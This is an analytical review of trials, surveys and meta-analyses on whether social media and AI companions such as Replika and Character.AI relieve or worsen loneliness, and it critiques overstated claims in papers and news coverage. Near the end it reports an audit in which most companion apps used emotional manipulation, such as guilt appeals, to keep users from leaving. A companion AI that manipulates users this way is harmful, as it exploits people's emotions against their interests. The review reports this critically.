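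Haidt and Rausch also point out that childhood maltreatment has an estimated effect on depression of d = 0.22, about the same as using less social media for a week or two. The comparison is misleading because the maltreatment figure concerns mental disorders later in life, while most of the trials measured questionnaire scores within weeks of the change. Equal values of d don't make the two harms equally serious when the harm from maltreatment may last for decades and the harm from social media may disappear within a month.

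### What a trial on individuals can miss

All the trials so far compare people who cut down on social media with people who don't, usually while their friends keep using it. Teenagers use social media together, so one teenager quitting may have a different effect from a whole school quitting.

A trial that assigns pupils one by one to quit social media can miss the effect of everyone quitting together. Suppose pupils at a school where everyone uses Instagram average 50 on a wellbeing scale. A girl who quits alone gains two points from sleeping better and loses two because she misses out on her friends' plans, so a trial of pupils like her would find no effect. If the whole school quit, she would sleep better without missing out, and she and her friends might meet more often. The average might rise to 53. The trial's measured effect also shrinks if the girl starts inviting out friends who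 are in the control group, because they benefit too.

A study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, which Haidt and Rausch describe, suggests that social media can be a collective trap. American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked about a month in which most others on campus also quit, students would, on average, have paid to take part. These answers show what students preferred, but people can be wrong about what would make them happier.

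Group effects could also work the other way. A gay teenager in a small town may have no local friends to replace the ones online, and would lose more if those online friends all disappeared at once. So researchers can't assume that the individual trials underestimate the harm.

Natural experiments come closer to measuring group effects, because a new technology reaches a whole area at once. Haidt and Rausch cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened as fast internet spread, especially among young people and women. They found one American study that showed an improvement and attributed it to a better local economy. Fast internet also brought games, films and pornography, so these studies can't isolate social media. The study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges can, but Facebook was then a text-based site that students used on computers.

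A more direct test would randomly assign whole schools to cut down on social media or carry on as usual. Such a trial is expensive because pupils in the same school influence each other, so 4,000 pupils in 20 schools provide much less information than 4,000 independent volunteers. The UK government's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) involved 13- to 17-year-olds, who are more central to the debate than college students. Some limited social media to 15 minutes a day, some stopped using it between 9pm and 7am, and some deleted their apps. The pilots used a small sample and interviews, and were not designed to measure causal effects.

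## Do AI companions relieve loneliness, as the experiments suggest?

Researchers have run far fewer trials of AI companions than of social media, and the best-known results are favourable. Writers on the subject often cite two of these results: that an AI companion relieves loneliness as well as another person does, and that 3 percent of Replika's users say it stopped their suicidal thoughts.

### "On par" with whom?

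The comparison with another person comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues. Replika's chief executive and her investors had told the researchers that lonely people used the app and that it helped them. In April 2023 the team recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and randomly assigned each to one activity for 15 minutes. Some chatted with Jessie, an AI companion that ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. The others chatted with another person, chatted with an AI that posed as a person, used YouTube, or sat alone without a device. Everyone answered three questions about loneliness, such as whether they felt left out, just before and just after the activity.

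| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Improvement (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| AI posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

The other person was a stranger from the same website, so the result doesn't show how a chatbot compares with a friend. If the software couldn't find a partner within a minute, it moved the participant to the AI posing as a person, so the human group contained only people who arrived at about the same time as someone else.

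The two improvements are almost equal, but neither was measured precisely. Dividing each change by its published test statistic gives a standard error of about 1.8 points for the companion and 2.9 for the person. The difference between the changes is 0.35 points, with a standard error of √(1.8² + 2.9²), or about 3.4. The confidence interval runs from about 6 points in the companion's favour to 7 points in the person's favour. Since loneliness fell by only about 7 points in each group, the person may have helped far more than the companion, or far less. The experiment was too small to show whether the two were "on par".

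The claim that the companion reduced loneliness more than YouTube did has a similar weakness. The drop in loneliness was statistically significant for the companion and not quite significant for YouTube, but that doesn't establish that the two drops differ. By the same calculation, the companion's advantage was 3.7 points, with an interval from about −1 to 8, which includes zero.

De Freitas and colleagues excluded 305 of the 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks. About three-quarters of those excluded had failed one confusing question, and the results held when the team put them back in. A bigger worry is that many participants could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find, because they had to predict how lonely they would feel after the activity, then do it, then rate their loneliness again.

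### Relief that lasts until the next day

In April 2024 the team ran a longer experiment. One group talked to a companion based on GPT-4, a newer model, for 15 minutes a day for a week, and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. The control group only rated their loneliness once a day. The experiment was finished by 314 people in the companion group and 362 in the control group. On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it, a d of 0.20.

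Loneliness also fell steadily in the control group, by 1.42 points a day, although these people only answered questions. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may have made them feel cared for. In the companion group, loneliness before each chat fell by about 1.35 points a day, based on the team's statistical model, which is almost the same rate. So the companion made people feel better for a while after each conversation, but there is no sign that the relief lasted until the next one.

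According to the working paper's abstract, an AI companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The version published in the Journal of Consumer Research, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the effect more cautiously, as "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, calls the benefit "acute rather than durable relief".

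Other people's summaries are less exact. Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes the paper's word "momentary", but also quotes a marketing professor who says that companions can reduce loneliness "on par with human interactions", though the experiment's only human interaction was with a stranger on a website. The article adds that the companion did better than YouTube, video games and social media, but that experiment had no group playing games or using social media. Those activities come from a preliminary survey in which 42 people named the technologies they use to cope with loneliness. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of a seminar by De Freitas, also claims that companions beat "other common technological solutions", though YouTube was the only one tested in that experiment.

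### Did Replika stop 3 percent of its users from attempting suicide?

Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty wrote, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One believed the app had been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life" on at least one occasion.

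The survey dates from late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. At the time, Replika mixed generated text with scripts by clinical psychologists, and referred users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. The finding is therefore about a product that has since changed, and some of the benefit may have come from the crisis line.

Thirty out of 1,006 participants is 3 percent, but the participants were an unusual group. Maples and colleagues emailed randomly chosen people from a list of Replika users. Participants had to be adult students who had used the app for more than a month and were willing to spend 40 to 60 minutes on a survey for a $20 gift card. Students who had found the app upsetting and deleted it after a week were not eligible, and anyone who had died by suicide could not reply. These gaps all make the app look better.

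The 3 percent may also undercount the people who believe Replika saved them, since nobody asked the other 976. If these students resembled Americans aged 18 to 25, of whom 12.6 percent seriously think about suicide in a given year, about 127 of them would have had such thoughts that year. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it, so some of the 30 might have survived without Replika. Others may be right that it saved them, but nobody can say how many without a control group.

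The survey is even less informative about harm. The researchers sorted the students' answers into four outcomes, all beneficial. Complaints appear separately as isolated comments, such as one from a student who felt dependent on Replika. If the app had pushed some users towards suicide, the survey would have been unlikely to reveal it. Maples and colleagues warn of selection bias and want more research before anyone draws conclusions about how well such products work.

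The paper's results section describes students whom Replika stopped from attempting suicide, but its abstract says that Replika "halted their suicidal ideation". Someone can decide against an attempt and still have suicidal thoughts. A later review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, repeats the abstract's version as a finding about "Replika users", without mentioning that they were students or that they had reported this without being asked. It then suggests that chatbots may work indirectly, by relieving loneliness and helping people manage their emotions. A survey without a control group can't show how an effect came about, and the 30 students were no lonelier than the other students surveyed.

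De Freitas keeps the claim about preventing suicide but also attributes it to "3% of Replika users" rather than 3% of those surveyed. Maples and colleagues put Replika's user base at almost 25 million, so 3% of users would be about 750,000 people, while the survey found 30.

### Two and three weeks with a chatbot

Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues, mostly at the University of British Columbia, tested whether the relief builds up over time. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group texted another first-year student, one texted a chatbot called Sam, and one wrote a single sentence about their day. All completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15.

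The changes in loneliness in the table come from 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The last column gives the share of participants who carried on the following week, when they no longer had to. It comes from Hepburn's interview with Li, *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*

| Daily activity | Fall in loneliness | Carried on afterwards |
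|---|---|---|
| Texting another student | about 9% | 33% |
| Texting the chatbot | about 2% | 14% |
| Writing one sentence | about 2% | 3% |

The percentages are hard to interpret because a loneliness questionnaire has no natural zero. If students average 40 on a scale from 20 to 80, a 9 percent fall is 3.6 points. On a scale from 0 to 60, the same answers would average 20, and the same 3.6-point fall would be 18 percent. The ranking of the three groups is the more useful result because it doesn't depend on where the scale starts.

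Li and colleagues designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend and expected it to help about as much as a fellow student. The result went against their hypothesis, and they had preregistered the study, so flexible analysis is unlikely to explain it. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the students' did, but students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, which fits the data, but the trial didn't test this.

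With about 100 people per group, the trial had only about a 30% chance of detecting a true benefit of 0.2 standard deviations over journaling, or somewhat more if the analysis adjusted for starting scores. So it is stronger evidence against a large lasting benefit from Sam than against a small one. Students did report less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling.

The comparison also favoured the humans a little, because the students who texted each other had first met briefly in the laboratory (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*). De Freitas makes the same objection and adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, though Li told Hepburn that it did. A fellow student, unlike a chatbot, can also invite someone to a party, but that is an advantage of human company and not a flaw in the trial.

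Reporters also overstated this trial's findings. Gizmodo's *Lonely People Are Better Off Texting Strangers Than Messaging a Chatbot* applies the result to lonely people, but most of the students weren't very lonely at the start. Li points out that they weren't complete strangers either, since they were starting at the same university at the same time. The paper's abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, says only that texting a peer "may be more effective". Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, thinks companions could still be valuable to more isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

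Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested a commercial product for longer. They randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The 155 who finished did their assigned activity on more than six days a week on average. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and community, on any of the four days when the researchers surveyed them.

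This doesn't prove that Replika has no effect. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, only a difference above about 0.31 standard deviations could be statistically significant. A true benefit or harm of 0.2 standard deviations would have gone undetected about three times in four.

The groups did differ on one measure, the desire for company and support. Replika users reported a stronger desire on days 7 and 14, about 1.9 against 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, but by day 21 the difference was no longer significant. Replika may have made people want more company, which could be good if they then called a friend and bad if they had nobody to call. The difference may also be due to chance, because the researchers compared the groups about 18 times, counting each measure on each day, and about one comparison in 20 reaches significance when there is no real effect.

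Their abstract describes another result as a possible "cause for concern". People who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their relationships more. But the effects they reported were mostly good, and their scores for social health did not show the same link to how humanlike Replika seemed. Some people attributed mental states to the word games, and those who did so more also felt that the games had affected their social lives more. Part of the link may reflect a habit of choosing high numbers on questionnaires. So users' own accounts of how a companion changed their lives, like those of the Replika students, are weak evidence that it did.

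These longer trials contradict the claims about De Freitas and colleagues' experiments more than they contradict the experiments themselves. People felt better right after talking to a chatbot in both De Freitas's and Li's studies. But none of these four experiments found a clear reduction in loneliness a day, two weeks or three weeks later that the comparison group didn't share.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

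Five recent reviews report average benefits ranging from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, partly because they pooled very different studies. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 randomised trials of chatbots that generate their own text, and looked at depression, anxiety and similar problems. *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness* (Meier, 2026) combined seven randomised trials that did measure loneliness, but it accepted any digital technology, including video calls and robots. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression and anxiety* covers 17 studies of older people who used chatbots, voice assistants or robots. *General-Purpose LLM Chatbots as Informal Step-0 Support* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of social connectedness, which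 it defines to include loneliness, perceived support, communication and empathy. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots that follow fixed scripts with those built on language models.

In the table, a positive number always means that people improved.

| Review | Studies pooled | Outcome | Average | Confidence interval | Prediction interval |
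|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 trials, 6,314 people | Mental health problems | 0.30 | 0.004 to 0.59 | −0.85 to 1.67 |
| Meier | 7 trials, 580 people | Loneliness | 0.21 | −0.17 to 0.59 | −0.63 to 1.14 |
| *Autonomous conversational agents* | 17 before-and-after comparisons | Loneliness | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.52 | – |
| Wei and colleagues | 4 experiments, 174 people | Social connectedness | 1.29 | 1.06 to 1.51 | – |
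| Du and colleagues | Scripted chatbots | Depression | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.51 | – |
| Du and colleagues | Language-model chatbots | Depression | 0.41 | −0.73 to 1.55 | – |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the average effect of 0.30 that these chatbots are, on average, effective. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.30 means the typical chatbot user ended up better off than about 62 percent of the comparison group. But the prediction interval means a new trial, with a different chatbot or different people, could find clear harm or a very large benefit. At −0.85, the typical user would be worse off than about 80 percent of the comparison group, and at 1.67, better off than about 95 percent.

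If true effects also follow a bell curve, roughly three in ten new trials would test a chatbot that leaves people worse off than the comparison group, and about one in five would test one with a benefit above 0.8. These proportions are calculated from the spread of results, not from a count of harmful chatbots. With only 14 trials, the spread is uncertain. The interval also isn't centred on 0.30, so it may come from a slightly different version of the model. Still, a school choosing a particular chatbot can learn very little from the average.

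Even the average effect is barely statistically significant, as the lower end of its confidence interval is 0.004. Zhang and colleagues registered their plan only in September 2025, while revising the paper, so the registration offers little protection against flexible analysis. They also found that chatbots designed for social conversation did better than those designed for specific tasks. This is encouraging for companions, but it compares different trials, and 14 trials give little basis for that.

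If accurate, the effect size of 1.29 from Wei and colleagues would mean that the typical chatbot user was better connected than 90 percent of the comparison group. The benefit would be more than twice the average in the 122 trials of other programmes against loneliness. But the estimate comes from four experiments with 174 people in total, about 44 each, and experiments that small often overestimate effects. Wei and colleagues also found that their average depended heavily on individual studies.

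The confidence interval is also suspiciously narrow. If the 174 people had been in two equal groups and all four experiments had found the same effect, the interval would run from about 0.96 to 1.62. The published interval is narrower, even though the results varied substantially between experiments. Some of the pooled effects may be before-and-after changes, which can look more precise than comparisons between groups.

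Wei and colleagues also pooled four surveys of 3,325 people and found no significant association between chatbot use and connectedness. The estimate was −0.10, with an interval from −0.75 to 0.55, so the surveys are compatible with a strong link in either direction. The review is a preprint, and the journal they submitted it to stopped considering it in May 2026. Citing the 1.29 without mentioning the 174 people, the surveys and the preprint's status is a misuse of the figure.

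The review of older people has a different problem. There were too few good comparison studies, so it used only the changes within the groups that had a chatbot, voice assistant or robot. In De Freitas and colleagues' control group, which had none of these, loneliness fell by 1.42 points a day, or about 8.5 points (about 0.29 standard deviations) between the first day and the seventh. The review's 0.35 is smaller than it looks because it divides the average change by the spread of the changes, not of the scores. If scores before and after correlate at 0.7, it equals about 0.27 on the usual scale. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in age group and length, but people who only answered a questionnaire improved about as much as the people in the review.

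Meier's result is the least favorable to technology, but it does not show that technology has no benefit. The review found no reliable benefit, but with an interval from −0.17 to 0.59, the average benefit could still be substantial. Meier also left out eight studies that lacked the necessary statistics, more than the seven in the review, and chose not to ask their authors for the missing numbers. The funnel plot was lopsided. Meier was somewhat reassured that trim-and-fill found no missing studies, but that does little to rule out publication bias. If there was any, the true average is probably below 0.21.

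The data in Du and colleagues can't show whether scripted or language-model chatbots work better. For depression, only the scripted chatbots had a statistically significant effect, so a careless reader could conclude that they relieve depression and language-model chatbots don't. But the average effect was larger for language-model chatbots, 0.41 against 0.27, though far less certain. For anxiety, the average was 0.71 for language-model chatbots and 0.15 for scripted ones, and neither figure was significant. Du and colleagues say that robust evidence for language-model chatbots is lacking, which is a fair reading of their numbers. Four of the five researchers work for a technology company in Beijing, so readers may also want an independent team to repeat the comparison.

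None of the five reviews pools only randomised trials that tested AI companions and measured loneliness as the outcome. Meier comes closest, but stopped searching in August 2024, before Li and colleagues or Guingrich and Graziano published their trials.

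## Do AI companions make people lonelier, as the surveys suggest?

In the trials, people felt less lonely right after talking to a companion, but two or three weeks later they were about as lonely as people who had kept a journal or played word games. The claim that companions make people lonelier comes mostly from surveys. In one of Common Sense Media's 2026 surveys of young people, 54 percent of daily AI users said they felt lonely at least sometimes, compared with 33 percent of the least frequent users.

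As with any correlation, there are three possible explanations, and they may all be true at once.

| Explanation | What comes first | What would happen if a coin toss decided who got a companion |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people seek out companions | Loneliness | Both groups would end up equally lonely |
| Companions displace people | Companion use | The companion group would end up lonelier |
| Something else causes both | A bereavement, a move or an illness | Both groups would end up equally lonely |

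Repeated surveys can show whether loneliness or companion use came first, but a bereavement between two surveys could still increase both. Only random assignment separates displacement from the other two explanations.

Age could explain the gap in Common Sense Media's figures. Older teenagers are more likely than younger children to use AI, and if they are also lonelier, AI users would be lonelier on average even if AI made no one lonelier. The percentages also describe users of AI in general, not users of companions specifically.

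### Surveys of companion users

The survey behind most of the headlines in August 2026 is *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. It covered 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. About 12 percent (roughly 133 people) gave companionship as their main reason. They scored 0.48 points lower on a well-being scale than people who used chatbots equally intensively for other reasons (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). Typical scores were between 4 and 5. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation, as large as the gap between single people and people with partners in the same statistical model.

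Everyone in the study used Character.AI, so the study can't show whether users are lonelier than non-users. Its well-being score also averages six questions, only one of which is about loneliness. The others cover life satisfaction, good moods, bad moods, social support and belonging.

The number of people users could confide in was more strongly associated with well-being than their reason for using a chatbot. Well-being was about half a point lower for each standard deviation fewer confidants. In a model that included confidants instead of intensity of use, the well-being gap for companionship users was only 0.22 points, with an interval that barely excluded zero. This would be expected if part of the gap arose because people with few friends are both unhappier and more likely to seek company from a chatbot.

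According to the abstract, the link between companionship use and lower well-being was stronger when interactions were intensive. The coefficients don't show that companionship users who chatted more felt worse, although the abstract's wording suggests it. One standard deviation more intensity went with well-being 0.30 points higher among the other users, and with roughly no difference (0.30 − 0.31) among companionship users. The gap widened with intensity because heavy users in the other group reported higher well-being.

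The self-disclosure result fits the abstract better. Among companionship users, those who were one standard deviation more willing to share personal matters tended to have well-being 0.30 points lower. Both patterns appeared when the researchers grouped people by their stated main purpose, but neither was significant when they grouped them by how they described their relationship with the chatbot.

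The study also doesn't show that heavy use is good for people. It found a positive link between intensity of use and well-being, but the intensity score includes questions about emotional connection to chatbots, so cheerful people may score higher on it. A company that quoted only this link would mislead people as badly as a critic who quoted only the 0.48.

The link between chatbot use and loneliness looks weaker in another survey. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. The correlation between session length and loneliness was 0.10, so session length explained about 1 percent of the variation in loneliness. Frequency of use was not significantly linked to loneliness. After adjustment for personality, social network and other factors, the coefficient for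 session length was 0.06, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.14. The coefficients were 0.36 for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distressed, and −0.32 for having a large social network.

This result doesn't show that there is no link either, because the interval allows for a small harm. Liu and colleagues also adjusted for problematic use, such as losing control over one's chatting, which could hide harm caused through such use. But they estimated this indirect effect at only about 0.02, and the survey can't show the direction of causation.

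They also sorted users into seven types, one of which, "Fulfilled Dependent Users", combined heavy use with below-average loneliness. The types overlap a great deal. Their average silhouette score, which measures on a scale from −1 to 1 whether people resemble their own group more than the next nearest one, was −0.04. The survey shows that some heavy users aren't lonely, but it is weak evidence that they form a distinct type that companions suit.

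### Following the same people for a year

The Stanford team later surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again after about 12 months, for *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). According to the paper's subtitle, sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction".

The researchers measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. None of these measures at the start had a significant direct link with well-being a year later, once the model accounted for initial well-being and later chatbot use. For intensity, the direct coefficient was −0.03. The significant links were indirect. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and people who did so a year later reported lower well-being at that point. This indirect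 link adds another −0.03, so use that was one standard deviation more intensive at the start went with well-being about 0.06 standard deviations lower a year later.

The indirect route depends on a link between chatbot use and well-being, but the researchers measured both in the same survey, so the two-wave design doesn't establish the link's direction. Time spent with other people has the same problem, because they asked about it only at the follow-up. If a woman's marriage breaks up in the sixth month, by the twelfth she may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. In the model, her answers would count as evidence that chatbots reduce human contact and so lower well-being. The same data would also fit a model in which a lack of company leads to chatbot use.

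Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had well-being scores from the start, so they could have tested whether unhappy people increased their use over the year, but their models of later chatbot use don't include that test. The 37 percent who came back also had lower well-being and used chatbots less intensively at the start than those who didn't. The team corrected for this statistically, but a correction can't account for unmeasured differences.

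Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the trial in which students texted each other, tested both directions in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). The study covers more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Participants answered four surveys over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. The results depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness.

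| Measure | Did more chatbot use predict more loneliness? | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about emotional isolation | Yes | Not stated in the abstract |
| Broader scale of social connection | No significant link | Yes |

This is the best evidence so far that companions make people lonelier, because use rose before loneliness did. It is still weak, because the effect appeared on only one of two measures and may be due to chance, particularly in an exploratory study. But the other measure is a broader, more stable scale, which could miss a real effect if scores hardly change within a year.

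Folk and Dunn suggest a loop in which lonely people turn to chatbots and then become lonelier. Each half of the loop rests on a different measure, and they urge caution about strong conclusions. The Association for Psychological Science article less carefully reports that even small increases in use made a difference on "measures of loneliness", in the plural. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* has a stronger headline than the paper, but its text notes that an observational study can't establish cause.

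### What Replika users wrote on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, compared Reddit users before and after they took up a companion. They matched 1,984 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" with people who had similar posting habits and vocabulary. One comparison group discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT, another discussed voice assistants, and the third posted about films or cute animals. They compared the year before each person's first post in a Replika forum with the year after. This is a quasi-experiment, which imitates a trial but does not assign people to groups at random.

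Software trained on posts from a forum for lonely people estimated what share of each person's posts sounded lonely. Afterwards, that share was between 63 and 106 percent higher among Replika users than in the three matched groups. A second method, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users, put the rise at 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points, or about one extra lonely-sounding post in every 170 to 230. Both descriptions are fair, but headline writers would be more likely to use the first and report a doubling. Language suggesting suicidal thoughts also rose relative to all three groups, while the results for anxiety were mixed.

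The subtraction removes fixed differences, such as Replika users having always been lonelier, but not the effect of an event that happened just as they started using the app. One of the 18 companion users the team interviewed had lost his girlfriend and chatted with a celebrity character that reminded him of her. Someone like him would write sadder posts after his first visit to a Replika forum than before it, whatever effect the app had on him.

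People may start using a companion app before or after their first forum post, and joining the forum may change how they write. Yuan and colleagues collected each person's entire Reddit history. If that includes the Replika forums, some of the rise in loneliness may come from people discussing it in a place where others do. The software could also misclassify talk about companionship as talk about feeling lonely. Its classifications were correct about 90 percent of the time in tests, which isn't very accurate for spotting something rare.

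The researchers call a randomised trial of companions "neither practical nor ethical", but Guingrich and Graziano had already run one that lasted three weeks. The objection is stronger for a trial of several years, which would be much harder to run.

### A randomised trial with a correlation inside it

The largest trial in this debate came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use a chatbot for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that answered in text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and a conversation task that was personal, non-personal or open-ended. This made nine groups of about 109 people. At the end, the researchers compared loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

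The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reported some differences between the groups, including an early advantage for voice over text that shrank with heavy use. The revised abstract reports no significant effect of any condition. The trial had about 327 people for each type of chatbot, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between two types, so it suggests that the type of voice doesn't matter much over a month.

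The most quoted finding is that people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers didn't randomise how much people used the chatbot, so this is a correlation, as in a survey.

If the chatbot had no effect on loneliness, the nine randomly assigned groups would end up about equally lonely. But if lonely participants chatted for ten minutes a day and the others for five, the heaviest users among the 981 participants would still be the loneliest. The claim that "a randomised trial found that heavy use makes people lonelier" would then be false, because participants chose how long to chat. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but it doesn't account for someone who falls out with a friend in the second week, becomes lonelier and chats more.

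The same kind of correlation can also favour the chatbot. In their week-long experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that people who sent more messages had a larger fall in loneliness. Longer chats may have helped more, or people who were enjoying the chat may have both kept writing and felt better. Someone who concludes that heavier use caused the change in loneliness in one trial needs a reason to reject that conclusion in the other.

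The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one for a month raises or lowers loneliness on average. All nine groups might have become lonelier, or less lonely, to the same degree, so defenders of chatbots are also wrong to cite "no significant effects" as proof of safety.

Researchers could randomise the amount of use by sending daily reminders to half the participants. Suppose the reminded group chats for 20 minutes a day instead of 10 and ends up 0.05 standard deviations lonelier. The extra ten minutes caused that difference, provided the reminders don't affect loneliness in any other way. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, the researchers would need about 6,300 people per group. That is a large trial for a university, though not for a company with millions of users.

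### From "associated with" to "directly led to"

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues weakened their claims over time. Their Character.AI survey first appeared in 2025 as *The Rise of AI Companions*, with a subtitle about how relationships with chatbots "influence well-being". In the abstract, they wrote that the link between companionship use and well-being was stronger for people without strong human support. The latest version has a neutral title, and in it they report no evidence that the link depends on the size of a person's social network. They also warn that the data can't establish cause and that well-being may instead influence companionship use.

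But public descriptions of the study suggested that AI companions make people lonelier. The headline of Stanford's own news release, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (Stanford HAI, 2026), uses the causal verb "worsen", while the text says "correlated". The release also quotes Diyi Yang, who led the research, saying that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The study didn't measure how people felt before and after engaging with AI.

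The release also says that intense use was linked to poor well-being among people with small social networks. In the latest preprint, these people did have lower well-being overall, but more intense use was linked to higher well-being among them, and the link was stronger than among people with large networks. Each standard deviation of additional intensity was associated with 0.36 points higher well-being for people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 points higher for people whose networks were one standard deviation larger than average.

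PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), published on the day of the release, hedged its headline with "could". The newsletter article *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reported that users who chatted more often rated their well-being lower, which contradicts the survey's main result on intensity. Osmonbekov's Fortune article, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026), has a cautious headline that says only that research suggests a bot won't cure loneliness, but its photo caption says a growing body of research "indicates it increases loneliness".

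The strongest wording comes from the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor collects news reports and classifies them as incidents, in which harm has happened, or hazards, in which it might. Its August 2026 entry on the Stanford research, *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being*, calls the case an incident because chatbot use "has directly led to psychological harm". The entry describes this harm as having already happened and as evidenced by the study's data.

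The survey found that adults who used Character.AI mainly for companionship had lower average well-being than other adults on the site. It surveyed people only once, so it can't support the claim of "increased loneliness", which requires at least two measurements of the same people. It also can't support "directly led to", because it gave no idea of how they would have fared without the chatbot.

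The entry labels this text as AI-generated and warns readers not to report it as the official view of the OECD or its members. People who count the incidents in the database, or who read only the classification, are unlikely to see the label or the warning. A correlation between two questionnaire answers then counts as a case of injury, alongside incidents with an identifiable victim and date.

Academic writing also sometimes makes firmer claims than the evidence supports. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) states in its review of earlier work that heavy, emotionally dependent use "can displace human contact and exacerbate loneliness", especially for people without strong human support. The word "can" makes this claim hard to refute, but none of the studies above establishes either effect.

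### The case for concern

People can find the evidence sufficient for concern without believing the OECD entry, because surveys, repeated surveys and Reddit posts have different weaknesses and yet mostly point the same way. But the studies share their most serious weakness, which is that people chose for themselves whether to use a companion and how much. The studies could therefore agree simply because lonely people choose companions everywhere.

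A better argument is that the reassuring trials lasted only a few weeks and recruited volunteers who may not have wanted a companion. If harm takes years of heavy use to appear, the trials would miss it, and researchers would have to rely on the weaker designs for now.

Companion apps could also plausibly make people lonelier by discouraging them from leaving. De Freitas describes an audit in which five of six major apps used emotional manipulation, such as guilt appeals, when users said goodbye, and these tactics made people stay longer. Some of that extra time probably comes out of sleep or other company. But when researchers followed up the participants in Guingrich and Graziano's trial four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

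Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers behind the Reddit study, compares AI companions to social media, which she thinks people embraced without asking enough questions. In Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, she argues for caution because "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us." This is more honest than claiming that the harm has been shown, but the same uncertainty is also a reason to be cautious about taking companions away from people who find them comforting.

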